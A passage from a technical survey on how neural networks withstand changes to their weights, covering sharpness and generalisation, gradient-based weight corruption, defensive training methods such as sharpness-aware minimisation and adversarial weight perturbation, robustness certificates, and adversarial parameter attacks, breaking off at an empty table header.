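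Other researchers have changed the geometry. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes work by Kristiadi and colleagues showing that any network's geometry is invariant if one states the measure of length and transforms it along with the weights. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point and measures curvature in the resulting space. Miyagawa proves that flatness in this space limits the error on new data for networks that fit their training data exactly under a squared loss, given further assumptions about the network and the data. The theory removes the ambiguity from rescaling, but it still requires a choice of length in the new space, so it does not single out one natural radius.

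### Whether flat networks do better on new data

Much of the interest in flatness comes from the hope that it predicts generalisation, meaning performance on data outside the training set. The intuition is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, and where the surface is flat, a small shift barely changes the loss. Early experiments, mostly on small image datasets, gave this some support. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more varied models, using a multi-step search adapted from attacks on inputs. They ranked the models by sharpness and by test error, then scored how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

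The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. CLIP is an image model pretrained on captioned pictures. Among 72 versions that other researchers had adapted to ImageNet, sharpness did not predict which was the most accurate, and the flatter versions did worse on unusual images such as sketches. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, although their error rates on one test ranged from about 45% to 95%.

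A controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests why earlier studies found a stronger link between sharpness and error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharper networks made more errors, but across all the ResNets the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. Sharpness tracked the learning rate, which helps generalisation in some settings and hurts it in others.

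Andriushchenko and colleagues also analyzed a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. Even in this simple model, the right measure depends on the data. A small sum suggests good generalization when the true rule uses few inputs, while a small maximum suggests it when the rule uses many inputs about equally.

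More recent results are mixed. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that a measure built from the entropy of the loss's curvature, and unaffected by rescaling, correlates strongly with generalisation. But Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that many measures computed from trained weights respond strongly to harmless changes in training. One is the path norm, which adds up squared products of weights along every route from input to output. For a ResNet-50 classifying pictures of clothing, changing the optimiser moved the path norm from about 10⁵ to about 10⁻¹ at the smallest training set sizes but barely affected test error. Layer rescaling does not change the path norm, so passing Dinh and colleagues' test does not make a measure reliable.

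Zhang and Louis also prove that when a network's outputs don't depend on the scale of its weights, two different training schedules can give the same predictions at every step while measures that depend on weight size grow by orders of magnitude. So ordinary training choices can produce the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues applied by hand.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, paired adaptive sharpness with a measure of the network's complexity, such as the size of its outputs. With well-chosen measures, a network that was lower on both than another usually had a smaller gap between test and training loss. This held across a range of architectures and training methods, though some settings remained unexplained. The result is compatible with the negative results of Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used sharpness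 alone and looked mainly at test error.

Cheng and colleagues found that sharpness measured with larger weight changes often explained generalisation much better than curvature at the minimum itself. The size of the change, or radius, typically mattered more than whether they used average or maximum curvature. A network's resistance to corruption at one radius is therefore weak evidence about its accuracy on new data, and may not show how the network ranks against others at a different radius.

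### The same network under two norms

The choice of norm matters even when the network and its scaling stay fixed. The CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-34 has roughly 21 million weights, so moving each by 10⁻³ is a change of L2 length 10⁻³ × √21,000,000, or about 4.6. Sun and colleagues' gradient-chosen change of L2 length 0.5, about a ninth as long, did more damage than this. The ratio is similar for milder damage. A change of L2 length 0.05 left 93.2% accuracy, about the same as moving every weight by 10⁻⁴, which has an L2 length of 0.46.

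The first-order formulas account for the difference. At equal L2 length, the L∞ rule achieves a fraction

(|g₁| + … + |gₖ|) / (√k · G)

of the rise in loss that the L2 rule achieves, where G is again the length of the gradient. The fraction is 1 if every weight has the same slope. If a share s of the weights have equal slopes and the rest have none, it is √s, so a gradient confined to 1% of the weights gives a tenth. The ninefold gap is what one would expect if about 1% of the weights carried the gradient, although this estimate ignores curvature and real gradients tail off gradually.

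Converting one radius into the other doesn't make the two limits equivalent, because each allows changes that the other forbids. A limit of 10⁻³ per weight allows a change with an L2 length of 4.6, which is well over an L2 limit of 0.5. But that L2 limit allows a single weight to move by 0.5, which is 500 times the per-weight limit.

### When random changes do more damage

Lu and colleagues compared random and gradient-based corruption at equal relative radii on three classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

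| Model (undamaged accuracy) | Change | ε_w = 0.01 | ε_w = 0.1 | ε_w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (92.35%) | Random | 0.41 | 11.11 | 67.69 |
| | Gradient | 0.44 | 2.63 | 70.87 |
| Fully connected network (98.04%) | Random | 0.42 | 15.37 | 65.27 |
| | Gradient | 0.41 | 0.99 | 66.90 |
| Convolutional network (99.13%) | Random | 0.29 | 27.13 | 79.87 |
| | Gradient | 0.39 | 0.44 | 86.15 |

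At a radius of 0.01, the two kinds of change do almost the same damage. At 0.1 the random changes do far more, and at 1 the gradient-based changes do slightly more. The result at 0.1 is surprising. Logistic regression on these images has about 7,850 weights, so by Sun and colleagues' first theorem, a typical random direction should have only about 1/110 of the gradient's first-order effect.

Lu and colleagues don't explain this, so the causes given here are inferences. One is that the gradient at a trained model is small and points in a direction where larger changes do relatively little damage. Training reduces error fastest along directions where the loss curves sharply, which can leave a small gradient along a direction where it curves little. For example, the loss (100p² + q²)/2 has a gradient along q at p = 0 and q = 0.1. A change of length 0.001 along the gradient raises the loss by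 0.0001, four times the average for a random direction. At length 0.1, a change along the gradient raises the loss by 0.015, while random changes raise it by 0.25 on average because they also move along p.

Another possible cause is that raising the loss does not always lower accuracy much. In an accurate classifier, most of the cross-entropy gradient comes from the few examples it gets wrong or nearly wrong. Following that gradient can raise the loss on those examples without making many correct answers wrong. This would fit the pattern at 0.1, where the most accurate of the three models lost the least accuracy to gradient-based corruption and the most to random changes.

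The attack's single step may also be too large. This could help explain the results for the two neural networks, and a multi-step attack like Zhang and colleagues' would test whether it does. It can't be the whole explanation for logistic regression, because its loss is convex and so rises along the gradient at least as fast as the first-order estimate.

Normalisation layers were the most fragile parts of Sun and colleagues' ResNet-34, but they are an unlikely cause here because Lu and colleagues describe none in these three models. Their absence might help to explain why small gradient-chosen changes hurt these models so little. The scaling of the changes is harder to rule out as a cause, because Lu and colleagues define ε_w as the relative change in the parameters but do not name a norm or say whether the limit applies to each layer or to the whole model.

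The reversal at radius 1 probably means little. Gradient-based corruption leads by only 1.6 to 6.3 points, and both kinds of change destroy most of the accuracy. A relative radius of 1 is also large enough to set every weight to zero, which gives every digit the same score and leaves about 10% accuracy. Gradient-based corruption left 21.5%, 31.1% and 13.0%, so it was not the most damaging change possible at this radius.

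Since the random changes lie within the same limit, the worst change at radius 0.1 must lower the convolutional network's accuracy by at least 27.1 points, about sixty times the drop the gradient-based attack caused. Even at a radius of 0.5, that attack lowered the network's accuracy by only 24.8 points.

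## Training networks to withstand corrupted weights

Ordinary training lowers the loss at one setting of the weights and ignores the loss nearby. Corruption-resistant training instead lowers the worst loss within a chosen radius:

minimise over w the largest value of L(w + a; D) with ‖a‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose a network could settle in either of two minima. At minimum A the loss is 0.10 and rises by a² at distance a, while at minimum B it is 0.05 and rises by 100a². Ordinary training favours B because its loss is lower. But if corruption moves the weights by up to 0.05, the loss can reach 0.1025 near A and 0.30 near B, so corruption-resistant training favours A.

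Computing the exact maximum loss is infeasible for a deep network, so each training step runs a quick attack on the current weights and uses the loss at the corrupted weights instead. This training does not guarantee that the network will withstand corruption, because a better attack may find a change that raises the loss further.

### A penalty on the gradient

For each batch of training examples, Sun and colleagues compute the gradient-based corruption â and minimise a mixture of two losses,

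(1 − α)L(w) + αL(w + â),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the corrupted loss counts. They use the corruption only to calculate this loss and then discard it.

To first order, gradient-based corruption raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₖ|) under L∞ and by εG under L2, where g is the gradient and G its L2 length. Substituting this into the mixture leaves one full copy of L(w) plus α times the rise. With λ = αε, the training objective becomes

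L(w) + λ(|g₁| + … + |gₖ|) against L∞ corruption, and

L(w) + λG against L2 corruption.

The sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries is its L1 norm, so training a network to resist L∞ corruption means penalising that norm. Resisting L2 corruption means penalising the gradient's L2 norm. Sun and colleagues note that Alizadeh and colleagues had already used the L1 penalty to prepare networks for rounding, which moves each weight by a limited amount.

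The penalty measures slope, not curvature. The slope is zero at the exact minima A and B, so the penalty has the same value at both. It can still have an effect in practice because training computes it on small batches, and the slope for a single batch is usually nonzero even where the average over the whole dataset is zero. Sun and colleagues found that minimising the original mixture sometimes gave better accuracy than using the penalty. They minimised the mixture for four of their five tasks and used the penalty only for the network that identifies sentence structure.

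### How much the training helps

Sun and colleagues attacked the trained networks with gradient-based corruption under an L2-norm constraint. They used Tiny-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, because the full dataset was too large for this experiment.

| Task and score | Radius of attack | Ordinary training | Corruption-resistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | None | 94.26 | 96.12 |
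| | 0.1 | 89.84 | 94.59 |
| | 0.2 | 71.44 | 87.92 |
| | 0.5 | 13.77 | 21.42 |
| | 1 | 10.00 | 10.94 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy (%) | None | 66.56 | 67.06 |
| | 0.1 | 60.70 | 63.47 |
| | 0.2 | 41.79 | 52.51 |
| | 0.5 | 1.07 | 7.92 |
| | 1 | 0.55 | 1.26 |
| German to English, BLEU | None | 35.33 | 35.69 |
| | 0.5 | 31.68 | 34.84 |
| | 1 | 11.17 | 31.25 |
| | 1.5 | 1.56 | 14.91 |

On CIFAR-10 and in translation, the training roughly doubles the radius a network can withstand. The defended image classifier does about as well at radius 0.2 as the ordinary one does at 0.1, and the defended translator about as well at 1 as the ordinary one at 0.5. The gain on Tiny-ImageNet is smaller. At radius 1, both CIFAR-10 classifiers are close to chance accuracy.

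The LSTM benefited most from the defense. An attack of radius 18 raised the ordinary model's perplexity from 70 to 452, but the defended model's only from 68.3 to 70.6.

Accuracy without any corruption also improved on all five tasks, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 fell by about a third. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the size of the corruption used in training up to a point, then falls as large corruptions begin to interfere with learning.

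A network trained against corruptions of a given length can still fail under an attack of the same length. The CIFAR-10 classifier was trained against corruptions of length 0.5, but an attack of length 0.5 reduced its accuracy to 21.42%. A likely reason is that each training corruption follows the gradient of one batch of 128 images, while the attack follows the gradient of the whole training set, which can point in a very different direction.

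Some of the measured robustness may also come from rescaling. Minimising the loss at a fixed radius favours larger weights wherever a normalisation layer cancels their scale, although weight decay opposes this growth. The table gives absolute radii, which cannot distinguish this effect from a real flattening of the loss.

### Defending with several steps

Zhang and colleagues extend the defence by running K steps of projected gradient descent on the weights for each batch. They then minimise the average of K + 1 losses, one at the original weights and one after each step. With K = 2, for example, the objective is

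(L(w) + L(w + a₁) + L(w + a₂)) / 3.

This takes about K + 1 times as long as ordinary training. It uses less than twice the memory, because the program can add up the gradients as it goes. Zhang and colleagues start with ordinary training and switch the defence on later, since corrupting a network that has barely begun to learn can harm its training.

Like Sun and colleagues, they found that the defence improved the scores of undamaged networks. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 94.5% to 96.3%, and the German–English BLEU score rose from 35.32 to 35.88. Their multi-step attack had reduced the Vietnamese translator's BLEU score to 6.66. When trained with the defence, the translator scored 28.59 under the same attack.

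The CIFAR-10 results are less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues trained the defended classifier with an L2 radius of 0.1. Under a single-step attack of that size, it had 94.5% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for the ordinary classifier. Under the multi-step attack, their accuracies were 55.3% and 55.1%, so the defence had almost no effect. At a radius of 0.05, the defence raised accuracy under the multi-step attack from 89.8% to 95.1%. Sun and colleagues tested their defence with the single-step attack, so their CIFAR-10 figures may overstate its protection against stronger attacks.

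For this classifier, Zhang and colleagues set K to 1, which makes their objective the same as Sun and colleagues' mixture with α = ½. More steps in training might have improved accuracy under the multi-step attack, but not necessarily accuracy without corruption. In German–English translation, the BLEU score peaked at K = 2 and dropped slightly at K = 3.

The defence also protects against accidental damage, which is the more common concern in practice. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002, added to the weights, cut the ordinary object detector's mean precision from 74.9% to 9.9%, while the defended detector still scored 74.9%. With its weights rounded to 4 bits, the CIFAR-10 classifier was 84.0% accurate after ordinary training and 92.2% accurate after training with the defence.

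### Parts that stay fragile

Defending a whole network can leave parts of it vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues attacked the German–English translator by changing at most 100 weights, either anywhere in the network or only in the last layer of the decoder. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Training | Undamaged | Weights anywhere, each by up to 0.005 | Last decoder layer, each by up to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
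| Ordinary | 35.32 | 18.30 | 0.00 |
| Defence of all layers | 35.88 | 35.72 | 0.82 |
| Defence of the last decoder layer | 35.44 | 18.10 | 22.45 |

Defending all layers almost cancels the attack on the whole network but barely helps against an attack concentrated on the last layer with four times the radius. Defending only the last layer almost cancels the concentrated attack but barely helps against the attack on the whole network. The Vietnamese translator showed a milder version of this pattern. Under the attack on the last layer, it scored 17.36 with all layers defended and 30.01 with only the last layer defended.

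Zhang and colleagues used a training radius of 0.002 per weight to defend the last layer alone, more than three times the 0.0006 they used for the whole network. This difference explains how an attack on one layer can do more damage than an attack on the whole network. It also makes the defences harder to compare, because a defence trained with a larger radius might have protected the last layer better. An engineer who knows which part of the hardware is unreliable can reasonably defend the weights stored there, but an attacker who can choose the layer will look for an undefended one.

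### Sharpness-aware minimisation

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) posed the same min-max problem to improve accuracy on new data. Their method, SAM, minimises the highest loss within an L2 distance ρ of the weights, together with ordinary weight decay. Zhang and colleagues describe it as Sun and colleagues' method with α = 1, which counts only the loss at the corrupted weights.

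Foret and colleagues motivate SAM with a theorem that bounds the loss on new data. With high probability over the choice of training data, and under some technical conditions, this loss is at most the highest training loss within distance ρ of the weights w, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². Lowering this bound does not necessarily lower the loss itself.

Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch, at the current weights w.
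2. Move temporarily to w + ρg/‖g‖, the gradient-based corruption of length ρ.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at the corrupted weights.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary training step using the gradient from part 3.

The temporary move makes the method sensitive to curvature. For example, the loss (100p² + q²)/2 has gradient (1, 1) at p = 0.01 and q = 1, so an ordinary step changes both weights equally. With ρ = 0.05, the temporary move takes p to about 0.045 and q to about 1.035, where the gradient is roughly (4.5, 1.04). The SAM step moves p, along which the loss curves more sharply, more than four times as far as q.

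The exact gradient of the SAM objective has another term, because the direction of the corruption changes with w. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save computation. Dropping it has little effect when ρ is small, since the term shrinks with the square of ρ. To their surprise, keeping the term made the results worse in an initial experiment.

SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. To compensate, Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training twice as many passes through the data and reported its best score. SAM still had a lower error rate in every CIFAR setting they tried. With their strongest data augmentation, it reduced a wide ResNet's error rate from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

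In these experiments, Foret and colleagues split each batch among eight processors, and each processor computed its own corruption from its share of the images. They report that SAM generalises better this way than with one shared corruption. But an attacker on a deployed network has to choose one weight change for all inputs, so the version of SAM that generalises best solves a somewhat different problem from defending against a single worst corruption.

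Later research has tried to reduce the computing time. The two gradient calculations in the original method cannot run at the same time because the second depends on the first. *SAMPa* (2024) presents a parallel version and cites several earlier attempts at versions that need less computation.

SAM's accuracy gains are better established than the explanation for them. Andriushchenko and colleagues' negative results on flatness weaken the original argument for the method. Cheng and colleagues' 2026 results are more favourable, but the radius mattered more in them than the choice between average and worst-case sharpness, so they give little reason to search for the worst direction in particular.

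### Certificates against weight changes

Testing a trained defence shows only that the attacks tried so far do limited damage. A certificate proves that no weight change within a stated radius can alter a given prediction. Certificates are easy to obtain for a linear classifier. In the two-weight example from the opening section, the certified L∞ radius for the input P is 1/2, exactly the radius at which an attack begins to work.

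Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, look for the largest L∞ radius within which any change to a deep network's weights leaves the correct label with the highest score. Computing this radius exactly takes too long for networks of realistic size, so they compute a smaller one that is provably safe.

If only one layer can change, the signals entering it stay fixed. The input z to each of its units can then change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of those signals, so z stays within a known interval from l to u. A rectifier outputs z unchanged if the whole interval is positive and outputs zero if the whole interval is negative. If the interval includes both signs, the output lies between the lines uz/(u − l) and u(z − l)/(u − l). For example, if l = −1 and u = 3, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1).

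The method carries these upper and lower lines through the later layers, using each weight's sign to choose between them. This gives a lower limit on the correct label's score and an upper limit on every other score. The certified radius is the largest ε at which the lower limit exceeds every upper limit, and binary search finds it.

When several layers change at once, altered weights multiply altered signals, and linear bounds are no longer enough. Weng and colleagues instead carry forward only the range of values each unit can take. These ranges are looser because they allow all units to reach their extremes together, even if no single set of weight changes could cause this.

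Weng and colleagues report that their certified radii are a reasonable indicator of how well networks withstand fault injection, in which an attacker alters stored weights. They also use the radii to limit how far rounding can move the weights in each layer.

*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler bound that shows how the damage can grow with depth. If every weight in one layer moves by at most ε, each unit's input moves by at most ε times the sum of the signals entering the layer. Each later hidden layer can multiply this error by at most its largest row sum (the largest total of absolute weights going into any one unit). At the output, the margin between two labels can change by at most the error times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. If all layers can change,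 the bound is the sum of the contributions from each layer.

Suppose the pixel values of an image sum to 100 and each later layer multiplies the error by 5. In a four-layer network, changing the first layer's weights by ε can move the margin by at most 100 × 5 × 5 × 5 × ε, or 12,500ε, so a prediction with a margin of 10 is certified up to ε = 0.0008. With 34 layers and the same factor, the bound is 5³⁰ times larger, and the certified radius drops to about 10⁻²⁴. Sun and colleagues' attack needed changes of about 10⁻⁴ per weight to visibly damage ResNet-34. The comparison is rough because ResNet-34 has normalisation layers and connections that skip layers, but a bound that multiplies worst cases layer by layer clearly becomes useless in deep networks. Evans and Tanner's later guarantee, which divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant, has the same weakness if one estimates the constant by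 multiplying per-layer factors.

Tsai and colleagues also use their bound in training. They add it to the loss, together with a penalty on the size of the row and column sums. This method doesn't require running an attack at every step, so it takes about as much computation as ordinary training. On MNIST digits, the best combination roughly doubled the area under the curve of accuracy against attack radius. Training directly against a multi-step attack did not work well in their setting, whereas Zhang and colleagues report gains for larger networks.

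Even so, the certified radii of these networks must be small. In one experiment, Tsai and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 digits, using a radius of 0.01 in the bound. An attack with a radius of only 0.001 reduced accuracy to between 67.9% and 75.1%, depending on the strength of the penalty. A certificate is valid only if no attack within its radius can change the prediction, so no method could certify correct answers on more than 75.1% of the test digits at that smaller radius.

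Another part of the gap would remain even if every certificate were exact, because each certificate covers only one input. In the two-weight example, the exact certificates are 1/2 for the input P and 3/2 for Q, so they guarantee nothing beyond a radius of 3/2. But no single weight change makes the classifier get both inputs wrong until the radius exceeds 2. Between 3/2 and 2, the classifier therefore keeps at least half its accuracy, which the separate certificates cannot prove.

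## Whether robust weights and robust inputs go together

For a single input, an attacker can replace any change to the input with a change to the first layer's weights. Suppose the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If the input changes by δ, the layer outputs W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ. The attacker can instead leave x alone and add to W the matrix

A = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖².

Since xᵀx = ‖x‖², the product Ax equals Wδ, so the layer again outputs Wx + Wδ. The later layers therefore receive the same input, and the network gives the same answer. The L2 length of A, treating its entries as one long list, is ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖, and no shorter change to W gives the same layer output for x.

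So if the loss on x stays low under every first-layer change of length up to ρ, it also stays low under every input change δ with ‖Wδ‖ ≤ ρ‖x‖. This argument assumes a fully connected layer. A convolutional layer must apply the same filter across the whole image, and the matrix A usually does not meet this constraint.

### Why the link fails for a dataset

The two-weight classifier from the opening section, with w = (2, −1), shows what happens with more inputs. Moving P = (1, 1) to (2/3, 4/3) brings its score to zero, and the equivalent weight change is (−1/2, −1/2). Moving Q = (−1, 1) to (0, 0) also brings its score to zero, and the equivalent weight change is (−3/2, 3/2). An attacker who changes the weights and wants both effects has to add the two changes, which gives (−2, 1).

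Adding the two changes works only because P and Q are at right angles, so neither change affects the other input's score. Similar inputs are harder to attack together. To raise the score of (1, 0) by 1 and lower the score of (1, 0.1) by 1, the weights have to change by (1, −20), which has length about 20, while either effect alone needs a change of length about 1. With enough inputs, most combinations of score changes become impossible. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, and a weight change's effects on 3,072 suitably chosen images determine its effects on all the others.

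Averaging the loss over the training set weakens the link further. A weight change tailored to one training image could raise that image's loss by 500 and add only 0.01 to the average over 50,000 images. A network can therefore have a low average loss under every small weight change and still be easy to fool on each image separately. The algebra gives some reason to expect robust weights and robust inputs to go together, but it takes experiments to measure how far they do.

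### Perturbing inputs and weights together

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, often works much better on the training images than on new ones. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* describes a ResNet-18 that, after 200 passes through CIFAR-10, correctly labelled 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images (its robust accuracy). In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy stays below 10 points.

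The researchers moved the weights in random directions and measured how fast the loss on attacked images rose. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at the 103rd pass through the training data. Until then, the loss changed little when the weights moved, and the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images was small. After that, the loss became more sensitive to weight changes as the gap widened. Two earlier studies did not find this pattern. They attacked the original network once and reused those images on the altered networks, which underestimates the loss.

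Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) tries to keep the loss flat by attacking the weights as well as the images during training. For each batch, it attacks the images with ten steps of projected gradient descent, then takes essentially a step of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) on the attacked images. It limits the temporary weight change in each layer to a small fraction γ of the length of that layer's weight vector. Attacking the weights adds only about 8% to the training time, because attacking the images already takes ten gradient computations per batch.

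Under an L∞ attack of radius 8/255, AWP with γ = 0.005 raised the ResNet-18's best robust accuracy from 52.79% to 55.39%. The gain was much larger at the end of training, when AWP with γ = 0.01 raised robust accuracy from 44.44% to 54.73% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.82% to 30.28% on CIFAR-100. AWP therefore mostly prevents the decline in robust accuracy late in training, which stopping early could also partly avoid.

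The gains also held up under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks. For a larger network, robust accuracy rose from 52.60% to 54.04% with standard adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with a variant called TRADES. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than a percentage point in both cases.

Random weight changes had to be about as large in norm as the weights themselves to flatten the loss as much as AWP did with γ = 0.005, and changes that large interfered with learning.

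The researchers attribute AWP's gains to a flatter loss, but they find that flatness narrows the gap between training and test robustness and does not make a network robust on its own. Of the methods they compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the highest robust accuracy, because training ended when the network resisted attacks on only about 60% of its training images. Raising γ to 0.02 gave the flattest loss of any AWP setting but lowered robust accuracy.

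The theoretical argument for AWP is weaker than the experiments. It bounds the error on attacked test images using the average rise in loss under random weight changes. AWP minimises the worst rise, which is at least as large as the average. But random changes with γ = 0.005 barely raise the loss to begin with, so the bound gives little reason to expect an improvement at that size.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found a similar correlation using measures of flatness that rescaling does not affect. Flatness fell as networks overfitted, and the variants of adversarial training that gave higher robustness also gave flatter losses. Both studies measured the flatness of the loss on attacked images, so their results do not show that a network with a flat loss on ordinary images will resist attacks on its inputs.

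### Sharpness-aware training without attacked images

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* by training networks with SAM only on unaltered images. The table gives percent accuracy before and after AutoAttack with an L2 radius of 32/255 (about 0.125).

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
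|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial, L2 radius 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

SAM makes the networks noticeably harder to fool without reducing their accuracy. The paper's main comparison makes the gain look larger (from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100) because its baseline was trained with Adam, which produced less robust networks than ordinary gradient descent.

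The attack in these tests is weak. Its radius is a quarter of that used in the adversarial training. The L∞ attacks in the same experiments had a radius of 1/255, an eighth of that in the AWP tests. Even against such small changes, adversarial training does far better, and a mild version reduces accuracy on unaltered images only a little. With a training radius of 16/255, the mild version gave 74.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 57.9% on attacked ones.

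The benefit of SAM also varies. It raised the robust accuracy of a wider ResNet on CIFAR-10 only from 39.6% to 42.0%. On images degraded by effects such as fog and snow, accuracy fell from 34.9% to 32.6%. But in a test on film reviews, SAM cut the success rate of one word-changing attack from 22.7% to 17.1%.

Zhang, He and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model in which a linear classifier combines one reliable feature with n weak ones. The reliable feature matches the label with probability p, and a small input change cannot reverse it. Each weak feature has an average of only η in the direction of the label, so an attacker can easily push it the other way. A classifier is more robust if it gives the reliable feature more weight relative to the weak ones. Ordinary training gives a ratio of

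R = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη).

Adversarial training with radius ε multiplies R by η/(η − ε), while SAM with a small radius ε multiplies it by about 1 + 2ε²/3. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles R and SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. The comparison is loose because the two radii have different units, but it fits the experiments in that SAM shifts the network in the same direction as adversarial training, but much less.

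The single-input link suggests another reason for the difference. In the paper, SAM's objective uses a separate worst weight change for each example, which would make it closely related to adversarial training. In practice, SAM computes one weight change for a whole batch or part of one, so it never trains the network against the worst change for each image.

### Flat regions where the network is wrong

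A flat loss can also mean simply that the network is confident. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for the sharpness of the loss in a network's last layer. For one example it is

‖w‖² × ‖φ‖² × (sum of p(1 − p) over the labels),

where w is the last layer's weights, φ is the list of signals entering that layer and p is the probability the network gives to each label. With two labels, the final factor is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it gives one label 99%. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a confident mistake looks as flat as a confident right answer.

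Walter and colleagues used the formula to track sharpness along the path of an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with an L∞ radius of 8/255. Sharpness rose to a peak, which they identify with the boundary between two labels, and then dropped almost to zero as the loss kept rising. The attacked images ended up in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong, which Walter and colleagues call the "Uncanny Valley".

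In another experiment, they multiplied the last layer's weights by a constant. With a constant of 50, the loss stayed nearly flat along most of an attack's path, then rose sharply. But this scaling enlarges the network's output scores without changing any predicted label, so the network misclassifies exactly the same altered images as before.

Walter and colleagues do claim a positive result for small input changes. They rewrite a change in the signals φ as a change in the last layer's weights, much as in the single-input link. They then bound the rise in loss by the sharpness times the squared size of the input change, plus a cubic term. They leave the slope of the loss out of the bound, arguing that it is zero at a minimum.

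*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this step fails for a dataset. At a minimum of the average loss, the slopes for individual examples cancel but need not each be zero. Opazo's counterexample has three copies of the input 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. If the input moves from 1 to 0.99, the loss for label 1 rises by 0.00232, more than 210 times what the bound allows.

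The missing slope also matters in trained networks. Opazo changed the signals entering the last layer of five CIFAR-10 ResNets by 0.1% of their length, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The typical contribution of the slope was 10.6 times that of the sharpness term. Opazo gives a corrected bound,

rise in loss ≤ G‖d‖ + D²‖d‖²/8,

where d is the change in the signals, G is the length of the loss's gradient with respect to them, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two labels. For small changes the first term dominates, and it measures sensitivity to the signals directly, which flatness in the weights does not. The correction removes the claimed guarantee but leaves the observation about confident mistakes intact, because that came from measurements along the attack.

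### Weight changes that leave accuracy intact

An attacker can also use the weights to make a network's inputs more fragile. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, define adversarial parameters by three conditions: they differ only slightly from the original weights, they give almost the same accuracy on ordinary inputs, and they make the network much less robust to adversarial examples. They score an attack by

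(share of accuracy kept) × (share of robustness lost),

which is 1 if the attack destroys all robustness and costs no accuracy.

The two-weight classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the data are P = (1, 1), with label +1, and R = (−1, −1), with label −1. Changing the weights from (2, −1) to (3, −2) leaves their scores at 1 and −1. But to flip either classification, an attacker now has to move the input by more than 1/5 in L∞ distance, down from 1/3. The weight change (1, −1) is at right angles to both inputs, so it only affects the scores of inputs off the line through P and R.

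Yu and colleagues use the same idea to prove that adversarial parameters exist for networks with one wide hidden layer. They choose directions at right angles to all the clean inputs and add small multiples of them to the hidden units' weights, with signs chosen so that the units' effects add up against the right label. The outputs on clean inputs stay exactly the same, but for at least half of those inputs, a small change along one of these directions now produces a wrong answer. Smaller allowed changes to the weights or inputs require a wider layer. They also prove that, for deep networks with enough layers, an estimate of robustness based on margins and gradients can become as small as the attacker likes.

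The one-layer proof requires the clean inputs to have no component in some directions. Yu and colleagues consider this clearly true of MNIST and CIFAR-10. It is plausible for MNIST, where some border pixels are always blank, but photographs usually vary at least slightly in every direction. For CIFAR-10, the construction would then slightly change the outputs on clean inputs.

The experiments don't depend on that assumption. Yu and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, VGG19 and ResNet56. Their attack, which needs only 500 images, first raises the loss on adversarial examples, then lowers the ratio of ordinary loss to adversarial loss to recover ordinary accuracy. The table gives ordinary and robust accuracy in percent when each weight can change by up to the stated fraction of its size. The attack on the inputs has an L∞ radius of 8/255.

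| Network | Limit on weight change | Random: ordinary | Random: robust | Chosen: ordinary | Chosen: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
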